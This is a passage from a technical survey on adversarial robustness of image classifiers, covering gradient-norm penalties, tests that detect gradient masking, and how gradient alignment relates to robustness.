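The L1 penalty doesn't compare nearby inputs, so it might have produced a staircase. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked their ImageNet model by measuring the curvature of the loss at 3,200 validation images and ELLE's linearity error at 10,000. The table gives averages for three Swin transformers. The last column is the square root of the average squared error.

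| Training | L2 norm of the gradient | Largest curvature | Curvature divided by gradient norm | Linearity error at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 0.060 |
| L1 penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 0.0043 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 0.0029 |

The penalty reduced the curvature by about six orders of magnitude, almost exactly as much as adversarial training did. The measurements vary widely between images, with standard deviations often above the mean, but the gap between the ordinary network and the other two is far too large for this to matter. Low curvature at the images does not by itself rule out a staircase, which also has no curvature at t = 0. The linearity error is better evidence because it compares points across the whole permitted region, but it uses random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

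Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore also measured the loss along paths from 1,000 clean images towards adversarial versions made with five PGD steps. At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had similar gradient norms and curvature. Further along the paths, both grew faster in the penalised network. Its loss was slightly lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the clean images, but higher further away. The researchers suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images.

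This is a mild form of the problem in the staircase example. The penalty made the loss flattest where training measured it, but some of that flatness was lost at nearby inputs the attacker could reach. This may account for some of the 4.5 points by which the network trailed adversarial training under AutoAttack. The gradients still lead attackers to adversarial examples, so this is not masking.

It is less clear why the penalised network did not learn a staircase. Training also used randomly altered versions of each image, so the loss would have needed a flat step at every version. A generally flat loss may be easier for a smooth network to produce than so many separate flat steps, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

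### Gradients in marked regions

Some researchers penalise gradients for a different reason, to stop a classifier from relying on irrelevant parts of an image. For example, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays may use hospital tags in the image. If someone marks the irrelevant region, training can penalise the gradient there.

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) did this with medical scans. It penalised the L2 norm of the class gradient outside the lesion by adding it to the classification loss. The tested version used the gradient of the difference between the "healthy" and "unhealthy" outputs, because pixels that affect both outputs equally do not influence the decision. With 64 or 128 training scans, the mean AUC over 20 runs (a measure of how well a classifier ranks unhealthy cases above healthy ones) rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for livers, from 0.776 to 0.783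 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for hearts, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. The standard deviations were between 0.017 and 0.042, so the evidence of a benefit is weak.

Like other gradient-norm penalties, the GradMask penalty applies only at the training inputs. The gradient outside the lesion can therefore be zero for a training scan and large for a scan with slightly different surroundings. The network would then still depend on those surroundings.

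Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tried to close this gap. Their method, R4, penalises the largest gradient in the marked region over all inputs that differ from the training image by a limited amount within that region. If this gradient never exceeds D, the mean value theorem guarantees that a change of size ε in the region alters the output by at most Dε. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser limit, Dε(1 + ε/2), which they justify by wrongly claiming that a bound on the gradient also bounds the curvature. On the staircase, the slope never exceeds 2s, but the curvature grows without limit as the steps get shorter. Their limit still holds because it is weaker than Dε.

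Finding the largest gradient exactly is infeasible for a large network, so R4 has three versions. One takes the worst of several random samples, and another searches with gradient steps. Both can miss the true maximum. The certified version instead tracks the range of possible values through every layer, which gives an upper limit that is safe but usually too high. (As printed, all three procedures measure how much the gradient *differs* from its value at the image. Used alone, such a term would not penalise a constant dependence on the marked region, so the experiments presumably penalised the size of the gradient as well.)

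The table shows accuracy on the group of images where each network did worst. The two "decoy" datasets contain artificial shortcuts, and ISIC consists of photographs of skin lesions. R3 is an older method that penalises the marked gradient only at the training images.

| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
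| R3 | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| R4, random samples | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| R4, gradient search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Every version of R4 did better than R3 on every dataset, which fits the idea that R3 leaves something unconstrained between the training images. Some of the differences are uncertain, since the standard deviation for R3 on plants was 20.6 points. The gain over the best earlier method, which combines R3 with a limit on how much the output can change, was also sometimes small. On ISIC, that method reached 70.9%, less than a point below certified R4.

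Ghitu and colleagues also calculated how much the gradient in the marked region could vary around each image. For the decoy skin images, the range fell from about 5,800 with R3 to 1.3 with certified R4. On ISIC, however, R3 had a much smaller range than certified R4 (0.0017 against 0.90) but still classified worse. They suggest that the R3 network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as to the marked regions, which would make its gradient stable but its classifications poor.

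### Learning rate and input curvature

Training can also make gradients vary less without any term that compares nearby inputs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a high learning rate does this. Training with large steps cannot settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, so it ends in flatter regions. They prove that the loss then also curves less as the input changes. For this they assume, among other things, that training has nearly converged and that a particular ratio between the sizes of the network's activations, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises.

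The experiments measured how far an attacker can turn the gradient's direction with a small perturbation while keeping the network's output nearly the same. The score runs from 0, for no change in direction, to about 2, for a complete reversal. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on Imagenette, a small dataset of photographs.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 score | Transformer accuracy | Transformer score |
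|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues call the third method explicit curvature regularisation, but their formula penalises the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient at the training images. Its low score on the ResNet-50 is further evidence that a penalty at the images can also make the gradient change less around them. The high learning rate did about as well with roughly a quarter of the computation.

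These scores measure how stable the explanations are. They are weak evidence of robust classification, which the researchers did not set out to measure. Replacing the ResNet-50's activation function after training gave a perfect score of 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%. A linear classifier would also score zero because its gradient is the same for every input, but FGSM would easily fool it if its weights were large.

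## Tests that reveal each failure

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the attack could not find one. Researchers cannot tell which from a single accuracy figure, so they compare attacks that should rank in a known order of strength. Athalye and colleagues listed five violations of the expected results as signs of gradient masking, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded the list into a long checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They said that passing every item is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defence to be robust, because some of the strongest known defences do not pass them all and some useless ones probably would.

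Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work with six indicators, most of them computed from the attack's own progress. They tried them on seven defences whose original tests had reported between 32% and 95% robust accuracy. After they corrected the faults in the attacks that the indicators had flagged, robust accuracy fell to 9% or less on all seven. An adversarially trained network with 48% robust accuracy triggered none of the indicators. These figures come from only 100 images per network, and Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

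### Steps, restarts and larger perturbations

PGD can correct its direction after every step, so it should fool a network at least as often as FGSM. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss. A very large advantage for PGD is also suspicious, according to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). Such a gap suggests that the gradient at the image is misleading while gradients further away are still useful, as after the collapse of FGSM training. There is no fixed threshold for "very large", because PGD should do somewhat better on any network with a curved loss. The comparison is also uninformative if the gradient is zero at every point where either attack computes it, since both then fail equally.

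Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't become more successful, and trying several random starting points. One of the defences that Pintor and colleagues examined had 48% accuracy after ten PGD steps and 0% after 100. Their indicator for too few steps divides the improvement in the attack's best loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and is triggered if the result is at least 1%. Another of their indicators detects a programming fault found in four popular software libraries, whose PGD implementations returned the last image they reached even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

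An attack that has stopped improving may be stuck. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the value they reached with an automatic step size. Doubling the steps would not have exposed this. Restarting from different points can help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports a handwritten-digit network whose accuracy under PGD was 69.2% with one starting point, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with 100. Accuracy was still falling, which suggested that PGD was missing successful attacks. The paper's gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% in a single run.

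Measuring accuracy under attack as the perturbation limit ε increases can reveal a weak attack. Accuracy should never rise with ε, because a larger limit also permits every smaller perturbation. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy rises with ε, or is still above chance at ε = 0.5, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. An attack that succeeds at a large ε may still miss adversarial examples closer to the original image.

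Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on six published robust networks, using ten images for each. The attacks failed on two to five images for five of the networks and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call the robustness results for these networks unreliable, but they did not run a corrected attack, so it's unclear how much the accuracy at 8/255 would fall, if at all.

### Transferred and gradient-free attacks

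An attacker who can compute the network's gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, and so should succeed at least as often. If transferred perturbations or a gradient-free attack succeed more often than a gradient-based attack, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

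Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 network with 40.0% accuracy under automatic PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 32.3% with another loss, but only 20.4% under the gradient-free Square Attack. This is strong evidence of masking. However, a network may still be easy to fool even if a gradient-free attack fails. Another network they tested had 71.4% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.5% under PGD with a suitable loss.

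RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, flags a result when Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this check cannot catch every flawed result, because Square Attack may also perform poorly.

How well a transferred attack works depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. For example, Pintor and colleagues attacked a network that compresses its input images, using perturbations made for the same network without the compression. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 74%, depending on the attack. An attack that took the compression into account reduced accuracy to about 1%.

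Random sampling is the simplest gradient-free test. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images. Finding adversarial examples that PGD missed would be a clear sign of gradient masking, but finding none is very weak evidence against it, because random noise on an ImageNet image typically has about 1/388 of the first-order effect of the worst perturbation.

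### Other losses and loss plots

To keep the gradient from vanishing when the network is very confident, Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio,

−(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 3, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −1/2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ratio, but it makes the cross-entropy and its gradient practically zero. One network's accuracy was 89.5% when automatic PGD attacked it using the cross-entropy, and 0.0% when the attack used a version of the ratio that targets particular wrong classes.

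The ratio can also weaken an attack. Pintor and colleagues tested a network that can reject suspicious inputs, and automatic PGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with the cross-entropy but only to 20% with the ratio. The network often gave all classes nearly equal scores, which made the ratio's denominator extremely small. Trying several losses is therefore safer than replacing one with another.

A plot of the loss around an image can show why an attack fails. Researchers usually move the image along the attack direction and one other, and look for flat or jagged areas. Such a plot covers two directions out of 150,528 for an ImageNet image, so it can easily miss irregularities elsewhere.

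Pintor and colleagues use a numerical version of this test. They draw 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and check whether the loss changes by at least 10% on average. The check can detect a loss that is noisy in most directions. It would probably miss a staircase in a single direction, because a random step of length 0.001 from a CIFAR-10 image typically moves only about 0.00002 along any chosen direction.

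### The checks on the gradient-norm model

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the checklist for their Swin transformer with the L1 penalty. The table gives the model's ImageNet accuracy at ε = 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.78% |
| 100-step PGD, with steps proportional to the gradient | 65% |
| 100-step PGD on the adversarially trained network, transferred | 63.59% |
| 100-step PGD | 54% |
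| AutoAttack | 51.58% |
| AutoAttack with twice as many steps | 0.02 points lower |
| AutoAttack with additional attacks and losses | 0.08 points lower |

The attacks ranked as expected for a network with informative gradients. Transferred perturbations did almost ten points worse than PGD on the network itself. Steps along the gradient's sign did better than steps proportional to the gradient, as they should when the limit applies to each colour value separately. Longer attacks hardly helped, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as ε increased to 32/255.

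PGD overestimated the network's robust accuracy by about 2.4 points compared with AutoAttack, which is a normal gap. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network whose robust accuracy was 31.0% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 27.6% under AutoAttack. Changing the loss explained nearly all of the difference. On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a gap of 7.1 points for the penalty (46.66% under 50-step PGD with five restarts, 39.60% under AutoAttack) and 6.8 points for adversarial training (48.85% and 42.05%). The penalty therefore does not seem to make PGD much less reliable than adversarial training does.

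The researchers do not report a separate accuracy for Square Attack, so readers cannot compare it with the gradient-based attacks. When they doubled the steps, they kept Square Attack at 5,000 queries to save computation. They transferred perturbations from only one network and compared average accuracies, without reporting how many images the network misclassified only under the transferred attack.

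The checks make it unlikely that masking explains most of the network's measured robustness. They cannot prove that its robust accuracy is 51.58%, because each attack gives only an upper bound, and an attack designed for this network might find more adversarial examples. A proof would have to cover every permitted perturbation of an image, which Carlini and colleagues note is often computationally intractable even for modestly sized networks. The proof would also apply only to the images it covered.

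### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Masking can also arise without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In some networks, the loss gradient was exactly zero for every pixel because the networks were more confident than the computer's number format could represent.

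In one example, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, whose exponentials are about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, which rounds to the first exponential, so the first probability was exactly 1. The second probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the calculation returned zero. The cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the one-hot label, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the gradient with respect to the pixels was also zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a second probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which the number format can represent, and its gradient was not zero.

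With only two classes there is no third-largest logit, so Mahmood and colleagues used just the difference between the two logits as an alternative loss. Its gradient does not pass through the softmax. The table shows the accuracy of a small ResNet-20 under automatic PGD with each loss. They trained one version of the network on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other on borderline marks as well.

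| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

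The cross-entropy results for both networks fail the larger-perturbation test. One network appears to keep perfect accuracy even when the attacker can replace the whole image, and the other appears to become more robust as ε grows. Starting the attack from a random point would not reliably fix this, because the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

Masked gradients do not always hide a weakness. For the network trained on clear marks, the attack with the logit difference also found no adversarial examples at 4/255 or 8/255, so this network may be robust to small perturbations.

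The same rounding would reduce a gradient-norm penalty on such images to zero, so one should measure the class gradients as well.

### Irregular losses in compression-based purification

Some defences try to remove a perturbation by compressing and reconstructing the image before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested several such systems on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. One used Hyperprior, a neural network for image compression. Its accuracy was 78.7% without an attack and 78.8% under ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

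The researchers then replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers. Even with 400 steps, accuracy was 78.9% with the real gradient and 79.2% with the random one (on 5,000 images), so the real gradient was practically useless to the attacker. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 48.8%. The best attack, which used Hyperprior in the forward pass and a second network trained to imitate it in the backward pass, reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

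The random gradient is a useful control for other defences too. If PGD does no better with the real gradient than with a random one, its failure is not evidence of robustness. If it does better, that shows only that the real gradient helps the attack, and a stronger attack may still exist.

The diagnosis is less clear for CRDR, a compression network with an adjustable setting for how realistic the reconstructed image looks. At 4/255, the high-realism version's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten PGD steps to 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Most of the paper's comparisons between defences used ten steps, so they overstate CRDR's robustness. The low-realism version had 7.7% accuracy after 400 steps. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides robustness that masking does not explain.

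Part of their evidence comes from plots of the loss. The standard deviation of the loss over the plotted area was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism. They interpret the two higher values as signs of some masking, about equal in both versions. But a smooth, steep surface can have as large a standard deviation as a jagged one, and PGD can climb a smooth slope easily. The comparison between attacks is better evidence. At 4/255, attacks with CRDR's real gradient did better than those with the imitation network, although at 16/255 the imitation sometimes did better.

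### Measuring the signs of the gradient

None of these tests detects sign flipping across pixels. PGD easily fools the network that learned the saliency shortcut, which shows that the network is vulnerable but not that alternating signs are involved. The tests below are based on how the shortcut works, and nobody seems to have applied them to a network trained with an edge term on the saliency map.

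One can compare the class gradient g with the edge map E twice, first with its signs and then with absolute values. Dividing the first cosine similarity by the second gives

R = (g₁E₁ + … + gₙEₙ) / (|g₁|E₁ + … + |gₙ|Eₙ)

because the norms cancel. R is an average of the gradient's signs, in which large gradients on strong edges count most. It is 1 if all the signs are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and 0 if the two balance. The two gradients in the four-pixel example have R = 1 and R = 0. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training on the saliency map converged in the network that took the shortcut, but they do not give the signed similarity for that network.

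A low R does not prove that the signs alternate. If the gradient is positive in the left half of an image and negative in the right half, R can be zero even though the sign changes only once along each row. A robust network could also have negative gradients along some edges because darker pixels there favour the class.

To test how gradient signs are arranged across an image, one computes, for each colour channel, the share of horizontally and vertically adjacent pixel pairs whose gradients have the same sign. This share is 0% for a checkerboard, about 50% for independent random signs, and close to 100% for a smooth gradient. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 99,904 such pairs per channel, so random signs would rarely give a result more than half a percentage point from 50%.

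Weighting each pair by the product of its two gradient magnitudes would make the count more reliable, because pixels with tiny gradients can change sign without much effect. Repeating the count for pixels further apart would also help. The pattern +, +, −, − repeated along a row gives about 50% agreement between neighbours, as random signs would, but 0% between pixels two positions apart.

The Fourier spectrum covers all distances at once. Muzellec and colleagues used the spectrum of the gradient to study the effects of pooling, though not to look for this shortcut. The test for the shortcut compares the spectrum of g with that of |g|. If the energy of |g| is mostly at low frequencies and that of g is mostly at high ones, the signs are responsible for the high frequencies. If both have strong high frequencies, some of the pattern must lie in the magnitudes.

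These measurements describe the gradient but don't show how much the alternating signs help an attacker. One could test this by running PGD twice, once normally and once with the perturbation forced to be uniform within small blocks. With two-pixel blocks, the gradient k(1, 3, 3, 1) still allows the full first-order rise of 8kε, but k(1, −3, 3, −1) allows only 4kε because its block sums are −2k and 2k. If a network resists the block attack much better than ordinary PGD, its vulnerability depends on fine patterns.

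One should take all these measurements before and after edge training, and also measure the gradient's size, since alternating signs do little harm when the gradient is small. A model using the saliency shortcut would have high absolute alignment, low signed alignment, frequent sign changes and low accuracy under PGD.

### Why uniform patches can miss alternating signs

Square Attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, with random signs in each colour channel. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets each channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose uniform squares because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them.

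Suppose, however, that the gradient is a checkerboard whose entries alternate between k and −k. In a square with an even number of pixels per side, the entries cancel, so a uniform change has no first-order effect. In a three-by-three square, one entry is left over, so a uniform change of ε has an effect of size kε, compared with 9kε for a perturbation that matches every sign. The effects of the vertical stripes also cancel, because the gradient alternates in sign along each stripe.

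The squares shrink during the attack. With the settings Andriushchenko and colleagues used on ImageNet, where the first squares cover 5% of the image, the side length falls from 50 pixels to three. Overlapping squares can leave narrower strips, so the search can match parts of the checkerboard, but never all of it, because the most recently placed square is always uniform. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the same schedule reaches single pixels after a fifth of the queries, so the problem should be less severe.

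The direction of the pattern also matters. If the signs alternate only from column to column, each starting stripe either matches the gradient or opposes it all the way down. The random stripes then typically achieve about 1/26 of the maximum effect, compared with 1/388 for random noise.

The convergence proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues requires the random changes to overlap, on average, with every possible gradient direction. They acknowledge that uniform squares do not meet this condition, although squares in which each entry has its own random sign do. On an ordinary ResNet-50, both versions fooled the network on every image, and the uniform squares needed fewer queries (73 on average, against 153). If independent signs worked better on some other network, that would suggest it is vulnerable to alternating patterns.

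AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks should find a checkerboard easily if the gradients are informative. A network with both failures is the dangerous case, because masking could defeat the gradient-based attacks while the alternating pattern weakens the gradient-free one. Running the version of the gradient-free attack with independent signs is a sensible extra check, though it may need many more queries.

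| Test | Failure it can detect | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM against PGD | Gradient masking | FGSM does better, or PGD does far better | Gradients that mislead both |
| More steps and restarts | Gradient masking | Accuracy keeps falling | An attack that stays stuck |
| Larger ε | Gradient masking | Accuracy rises or stays above chance | Adversarial examples closer to the image |
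| Transferred perturbations | Gradient masking | They do better than PGD on the network itself | Weaknesses the substitute does not share |
| Gradient-free attack | Gradient masking | It does better than PGD | Alternating patterns, if it uses uniform patches |
| Alternative losses | Gradient masking by an overconfident softmax | Accuracy falls sharply | Masking elsewhere in the network |
| Random gradient as a control | Gradient masking | The real gradient does no better | Gradients that are only partly misleading |
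| Loss plots | Gradient masking | Flat or jagged areas | Directions outside the plot |
| Signed against absolute alignment | Sign flipping across pixels | High absolute and low signed alignment | Whether the signs alternate or change only between large regions |
| Sign agreement between neighbours | Sign flipping across pixels | Agreement near or below 50% | Whether the gradient is large enough to matter |
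| Spectrum of g against that of \|g\| | Sign flipping across pixels | High frequencies mainly in g | Whether the gradient is large enough to matter |
| PGD with uniform blocks | Vulnerability to fine patterns | Much weaker than ordinary PGD | Patterns coarser than the blocks |

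## What signed regularisers prevent and what they leave open

If a training term keeps the gradient's signs, a network cannot satisfy it by alternating them freely from pixel to pixel. Edge regularisation of the signed class gradient uses such a term, the cosine similarity between the gradient and a fixed target. Flipping the gradient's sign at a pixel where it matches the target's lowers the similarity.

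Another approach penalises differences between the gradients of neighbouring pixels. Erion and colleagues penalise the total variation of signed attribution maps, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. Squaring the differences has a similar effect. For given magnitudes, both versions penalise neighbouring values more when their signs differ.

Roth and colleagues proposed a quadratic penalty in 2018 that sums Cᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ over all pairs of pixels i and j, where C is the covariance matrix of a random perturbation. The sum is the variance of the first-order change in the loss under that perturbation. Reversing the sign of gᵢ alone reverses the sign of its product with every other gⱼ, so the penalty depends on the signs unless the changes at different pixels are uncorrelated.

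The table shows scores for the two gradients from the four-pixel example. For the last three rows, we assume a variance of 1 at each pixel and a correlation of ρ between neighbours, ρ² between pixels two apart and ρ³ between pixels three apart.

| Training term | k(1, 3, 3, 1) | k(1, −3, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the edge map, signs kept | 1 | 0 |
| Squared neighbour differences, signs kept | 8k² | 68k² |
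| Squared neighbour differences, absolute values | 8k² | 8k² |
| Covariance penalty, ρ = 0.9 | 58.2k² | 1.26k² |
| Covariance penalty, ρ = 0 | 20k² | 20k² |
| Covariance penalty, ρ = −0.9 | 1.26k² | 58.2k² |

The covariance penalty ignores signs when ρ = 0, because it is then the squared L2 norm. With ρ = 0.9 it depends on signs, but it penalises the smooth gradient 46 times as heavily as the alternating one, so it would push a network towards alternating signs. To discourage alternating signs, C has to describe perturbations that change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

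The smoothness penalty is zero for a uniform gradient k(1, 1, 1, 1), however large k is, even though an attacker can use that gradient to raise the loss by 4kε.

### Alignment and the distance to the class boundary

Why should a gradient with the right signs make a network harder to fool? For a linear classifier there is an exact answer, which comes from Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Their classifier computes the score z · x from an image x and a list of weights z, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. The gradient of the score is z for every image. The shortest perturbation that changes the class, measured by its L2 norm, has length

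|z · x| / ‖z‖

This is the normalised margin, the distance from the image to the class boundary. It equals ‖x‖ times the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the image and the gradient, so for a given image, better alignment means a larger distance.

Suppose the image itself is (1, 3, 3, 1). With weights (1, 3, 3, 1), the distance is 20/4.47 = 4.47. With weights (1, −3, 3, −1), the score is zero, so the image lies on the boundary and the smallest perturbation can change its class. A comparison of absolute values would rate both classifiers as perfectly aligned. (The formula of Etmann and colleagues also contains an absolute value, but it applies to the complete sum, after positive and negative products have cancelled.)

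The equality depends on the L2 norm. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the relevant distance is |z · x| divided by the L1 norm of z. The perfectly aligned weights then give 20/8 = 2.5, while the weights (0, 1, 1, 0) give 6/2 = 3, even though their cosine similarity to the image is only 0.95.

A constant term also breaks the equality. With the score z · x + b, where z = (1, 3, 3, 1) and b = −20, alignment is perfect but the image again lies on the boundary. Etmann and colleagues show that for a ReLU network without such constants, the first-order distance estimate still equals the alignment, provided one uses the difference between the competing classes' gradients. For a network with constants, they prove only that the estimated distance is at most the alignment plus a correction. Poor alignment and a small correction therefore rule out a large distance, but good alignment does not guarantee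 one.

Their experiments on ImageNet and MNIST fit the theory in that training for robustness produced alignment, but they did not test whether training for alignment produces robustness. Among ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with a squared gradient penalty of varying strength, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, the alignment stopped rising in the most robust networks.

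The margin argument also does not apply directly to edge regularisation, which targets a map of squared brightness changes rather than the image. The class boundary of a linear classifier depends on z · x, and little can be inferred about that product from the similarity between z and the edge map.

### Correlated pixels and the data manifold

A different argument starts from the statistics of photographs. If four pixels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 per step, the variance of a linear score with gradient g over many images follows the same formula as the covariance penalty. It is 58.2k² for the smooth gradient and 1.26k² for the alternating one. The standard deviations are about 7.6k and 1.1k, but an attacker can change the score by 8kε in both cases.

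Suppose that fitting the training data keeps the standard deviation of the score at 10. Then k can be about 1.3 for the smooth gradient, which lets the attacker move the score by 10ε, and about 8.9 for the alternating one, which lets the attacker move it by 71ε. A term that favours smooth, signed gradients can therefore shrink the gradient even if it doesn't penalise size directly.

The argument assumes that fitting the data limits how much the score varies. Some variation helps classification, because images of different classes should get different scores. Only variation unrelated to the class, such as that caused by a change in lighting, reliably raises the loss. Real edge maps also consist largely of thin lines, so a gradient that matches one perfectly is less smooth than (1, 3, 3, 1). The argument makes the success of signed edge regularisation more plausible but does not prove that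 this is why it worked.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed a more general version. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At each image, some directions run along the surface towards other plausible images, and the rest lead off it. They call a model off-manifold robust if noise in the off-manifold directions changes its output much less than noise in all directions does.

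For very small Gaussian noise, this share equals the off-manifold share of the squared length of the gradient g. A small noise vector u changes the output by g · u. If every entry of u has variance σ², the average of (g · u)² is σ² times the squared length of g. Removing the on-manifold part of the noise leaves σ² times the squared length of the off-manifold part of g, and σ² cancels in the ratio. If four-pixel images differed only in overall brightness, 20% of the smooth gradient's squared length would be off-manifold, compared with 100% of the alternating gradient's.

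This also suggests why a gradient-norm penalty reduces accuracy less than one might expect. The squared norm is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The penalty conflicts with the classification loss only when it shrinks the on-manifold part, because the classifier has to respond to real differences between images. Without a penalty, the data restrict the gradient only along the manifold, so large gradients with alternating signs can remain in the other directions.

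To check this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at many strengths of regularisation, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Under very strong regularisation, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The networks' gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model when regularisation was of intermediate strength.

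These experiments used norm penalties, noise and similar methods, so they don't test alignment as a training target. Off-manifold robustness is a ratio, so it stays the same if the gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, and it concerns random noise. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

Their theory also gives a reason to doubt edges as a target. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie only along directions that carry information about the class. An edge map includes the outlines of background objects, which an ideal classifier may not respond to.

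### Training gradients towards signed targets

Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if following them changes an image in ways that people associate with the chosen class. Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have such gradients by giving every class its own signed target. Besides targets based on class averages and diffusion models, they tried two simpler ones. One pointed from the current image towards a single arbitrary training image of the class, and the other towards the most similar image in a limited sample of the class. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks are from AutoAttack.

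| Target or method | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 13.50% | 46.63% |
| Average of the class | 81.41% | 11.24% | 47.25% |
| Most similar image of the class | 80.65% | 7.51% | 42.12% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 23.97% | 55.39% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.49% | 37.59% | 56.57% |
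| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 19.63% | 60.82% |

All four targets made the network much more robust. The arbitrary image did about as well as the class average, which is surprising if robustness depends on how meaningful the target is. A photograph of one horse is a poor guide to what would make another picture look more like a horse, but it has the smooth structure of a natural image. If the correlated-pixel argument is right, that structure alone should help somewhat. The diffusion targets did clearly better, so the content of the target seems to matter as well.

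Compared with adversarial training, the methods did better against L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect this is because cosine similarity is based on the L2 norm. The margin argument supports this explanation, since alignment equals the distance to the boundary only for L2 perturbations. When they doubled the L2 limit to 1.0, the network with diffusion targets kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the network adversarially trained at 0.5. When they doubled the L∞ limit to 16/255, L∞ adversarial training did better, with 8.02% accuracy compared with 1.92% for diffusion targets.

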